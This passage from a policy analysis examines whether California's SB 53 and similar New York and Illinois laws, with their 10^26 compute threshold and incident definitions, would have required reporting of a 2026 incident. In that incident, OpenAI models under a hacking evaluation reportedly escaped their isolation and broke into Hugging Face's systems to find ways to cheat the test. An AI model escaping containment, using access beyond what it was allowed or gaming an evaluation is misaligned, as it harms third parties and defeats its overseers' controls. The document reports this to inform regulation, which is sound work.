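The Illinois legislature has a convenient opportunity to change its threshold during 2027, because the Act's most expensive requirements, for safety frameworks and independent audits, don't begin until 1 January 2028. The Act also had broad support at the outset, including a unanimous vote in the House.

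### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they found an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages and used it to get online. They then combined other flaws with stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for information that would help them cheat on the test. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* identifies two of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release.

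SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The table compares these with press accounts of the hack, none of which describes a death or an injury.

| Incident that a developer must report | How the Hugging Face hack compares |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or takes a frontier model's parameters, and death or bodily injury results | No reported injury |
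| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | A cyberattack without human oversight is the right kind of conduct, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

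The fourth kind is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. It excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking, and the models were supposed to attack targets inside the test environment. The statute doesn't settle whether the breakout counts. A regulator could argue that the exclusion didn't apply because breaking out of the environment was different behaviour. OpenAI could answer that exploiting a software flaw isn't a "deceptive technique" against the developer.

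Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials decided the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. The legislature had also narrowed SB 53 itself. According to the Assembly analysis, one of the last changes to the bill limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm.

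### Whether the compute threshold mattered

SB 53 doesn't count a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer as a frontier model, and it only encourages developers to report incidents involving such models. Because of this threshold, the law might not have required anyone to report the hack even if people had been hurt. McCandlish blames the threshold and says the state's review attributes the gap to the law's reliance on compute.

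The governor's executive order of 18 September 2026 suggests that the gap comes from the definition of an incident. It asked for ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as quoted by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). CalMatters also attributes the gap to the high bar for reportable incidents. The governor's published list of recommendations from the later review doesn't mention the compute threshold as a cause, so McCandlish's account remains unconfirmed.

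The training compute of the two named models is unknown, but the text of the law is enough to settle most of the question. If training GPT-5.6 Sol took 3 × 10^26 operations, it would be a frontier model, but OpenAI would still have had nothing to report under the first three categories, because the hack caused no injury or damage on the required scale. If each model involved took only 8 × 10^25 operations to train, none would be a frontier model, and OpenAI would have had no duty to report even if the agents had shut down a hospital and patients had died.

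The definition of an incident therefore excluded the hack, unless it arguably fell within the fourth category. The compute threshold may have excluded it too. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would not have solved the problem with the definition. To be sure of covering a similar hack, the legislature would have to change both the threshold and the definition, because a wider definition alone would not cover a model below the threshold.

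SB 53's whistleblower rules apply to employees of frontier developers, but their definition of a dangerous incident covers any foundation model, whatever its training compute. An OpenAI employee who manages such risks could therefore have legal protection when warning the attorney general about a small model, even though the company would not have to report an incident involving it. The legislature could also use the term "foundation model" in the rules for incident reports. The compute threshold would then still determine which companies have to report, but it would no longer exempt their smaller models.

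OpenAI proposed a narrower correction on 22 August. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it asked California to require companies to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording covers the Hugging Face hack and doesn't require an injury. But if the duty applied only to "frontier models", whether OpenAI had to monitor a model would still depend on that model's training compute.

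The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). That law has no compute threshold. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public about it. It is asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's business practices and impose civil penalties. Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

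If the suit succeeds, developers will know that California law can still apply to them when their model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But general law of this kind applies after harm has occurred. It doesn't specify in advance which precautions developers should take or require them to report near misses, and a court may take years to decide the case.

### What the state recommended in November

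The Government Operations Agency, which oversees the Department of Technology, published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November, with advice from four outside experts. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes recommendations for basic standards that would bind "all AI companies" and for outside testers to check models at each stage from training to deployment.

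If the basic standards applied to literally "all AI companies", the compute threshold would no longer determine who has to meet them. They would cover a start-up that fine-tunes a small model for customer service as well as OpenAI. That would conflict with SB 53's stated aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, unless the standards for small models were very light. The phrase comes from a press release, however, and the legal definition may well differ. Another recommendation, as described by CalMatters, would require only developers of "large AI systems" to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. The state would still need a way to decide which systems are large.

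Some other recommendations would help a regulator keep the threshold current. For example, developers would have to disclose how much computation they use to automate AI development. This differs from training compute because it includes the work of AI agents that write code and run experiments, but the state would regularly receive a compute figure from the companies.

The report also recommends shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which would only speed up reports that companies already have to make. Its proposal to widen the list of reportable incidents matters more for cases like the Hugging Face hack.

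Licensed auditors could make a capability trigger more practical. Newsom had already signed laws that create a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations. The November report suggests that the state might assign evaluations itself, so that companies would not choose their own testers. The testers' independence would matter even more if test results determined which duties a company had. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

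The Department of Technology still has to do its own review and answer the specific questions in SB 53 about the law's three definitions. The governor ordered the November report, which covers AI safety in general. CalMatters' coverage of that report mentions no separate review from the department, whose deadline was still six weeks away.

That November, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), also listed the question of who the law should cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The report defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers decide on stricter rules. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims. The report also says that California needs to strengthen evaluation and ensure that the government receives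 enough information about serious incidents.

A law meant to produce evidence should cover the models the government knows least about, including efficient models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If the threshold excludes these models, officials will learn most about large training runs and may conclude from their own data that size is what matters.

People who help write the advice often go on to work for AI companies or the government. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group and contributed to the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic. Another co-author now works at California's Office of Emergency Services. The Carnegie report discloses these moves, and people with the right knowledge and no such ties would be hard to find. But the Department of Technology will need its own evidence when it weighs advice from companies that a new threshold would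 affect.

### Yearly advice and advice after an incident

Advice after an incident has so far been faster than the annual review. OpenAI disclosed the hack on 21 July 2026, Newsom ordered recommendations on 18 September, and the state published them 120 days after the disclosure. SB 53 gave the Department of Technology 15 months from the governor's signature to deliver its first review. The comparison is a little unfair to the department, because a statutory deadline doesn't show how quickly it could work in an emergency. Neither process has yet changed a definition, which would require a vote in the legislature.

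Urgency also affects what gets changed. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", the two faults the hack exposed, but his pledge did not mention the compute threshold. A model that reaches a dangerous ability with a tenth of the previous compute doesn't make news until somebody misuses it, so lawmakers who react to incidents will tend to notice too late that dangerous abilities have gradually come to need less compute. A yearly review, even if slow, is better suited to that problem.

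The review will work poorly, though, if the state doesn't collect reports of the relevant incidents. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under the current definition of such incidents, that summary could omit every hack like the one at Hugging Face, and companies don't have to report any incident involving models below the threshold. The department would then see few official reports suggesting that either definition was too narrow. Widening the incident list would therefore also help the department review the compute threshold.

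Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote the three state laws, doubt that legislation can move quickly enough. On 4 September, they asked the leading developers to negotiate a safety pact among themselves, with outside verification, because AI progress would probably "exceed the current speed of government action", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They did not want the pact to replace legislation. A private agreement could start sooner than a new statute, but the companies could change its terms without anyone else's approval.

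### One number in three states

The three states use the same threshold, which makes their laws much easier to comply with. A developer can calculate a model's training compute once, determine whether it is a frontier model under all three laws, and build a single compliance programme. Mondaq calls the result essentially a national framework, because the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in one of the states. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws.

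Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It would instead cover any entity that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. At Heim and Koessler's price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the shared threshold. If several states adopted tests like this, a developer might have to report a model in one state but not in another, and the public would have trouble comparing the results.

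*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, supports their emphasis on disclosure. Bailey's reason is that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for letting companies describe their own safety practices, but it also applies to the threshold that determines who has duties under these laws. The threshold is a detailed technical rule, and all three states have fixed it in statute.

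All three states use the 10^26 threshold, so if it is too high, efficient models fall outside the duties in all of them, and no state produces evidence from a lower threshold. The states also share much of the definition of a critical incident. According to Mondaq's summary, Illinois requires developers to report a loss of control when it causes death or injury, so its law probably wouldn't have required a report of the Hugging Face hack, for the same reason as California's. Cities in California can't address these gaps with their own rules, because SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

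The Reason Foundation argues that a flexible scope would help keep state laws consistent until there is a federal one. That holds only if the states adjust their thresholds together, because three agencies weighing the evidence separately could easily choose different ones.

A single state could nevertheless lower the threshold for most of the industry. Suppose California changed its figure to 10^25 while New York and Illinois kept 10^26. A developer releasing a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations to Californians would have to publish a report on it, which people in every state could read. Raising the threshold is harder. If Illinois alone moved to 10^27, developers would still have to comply with the other two laws, so a company that wanted relief would need all three legislatures to act, or Congress to override them.

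The first state to lower its threshold would face more political risk than legal risk. Differences between state laws are a standard argument for a federal law that overrides them, and a state that lowered its threshold alone would add to those differences. California is still the most likely to try, because its department must raise the question with the legislature every year. SB 53 requires the department to consider federal and international thresholds, but it does not mention those of other states.
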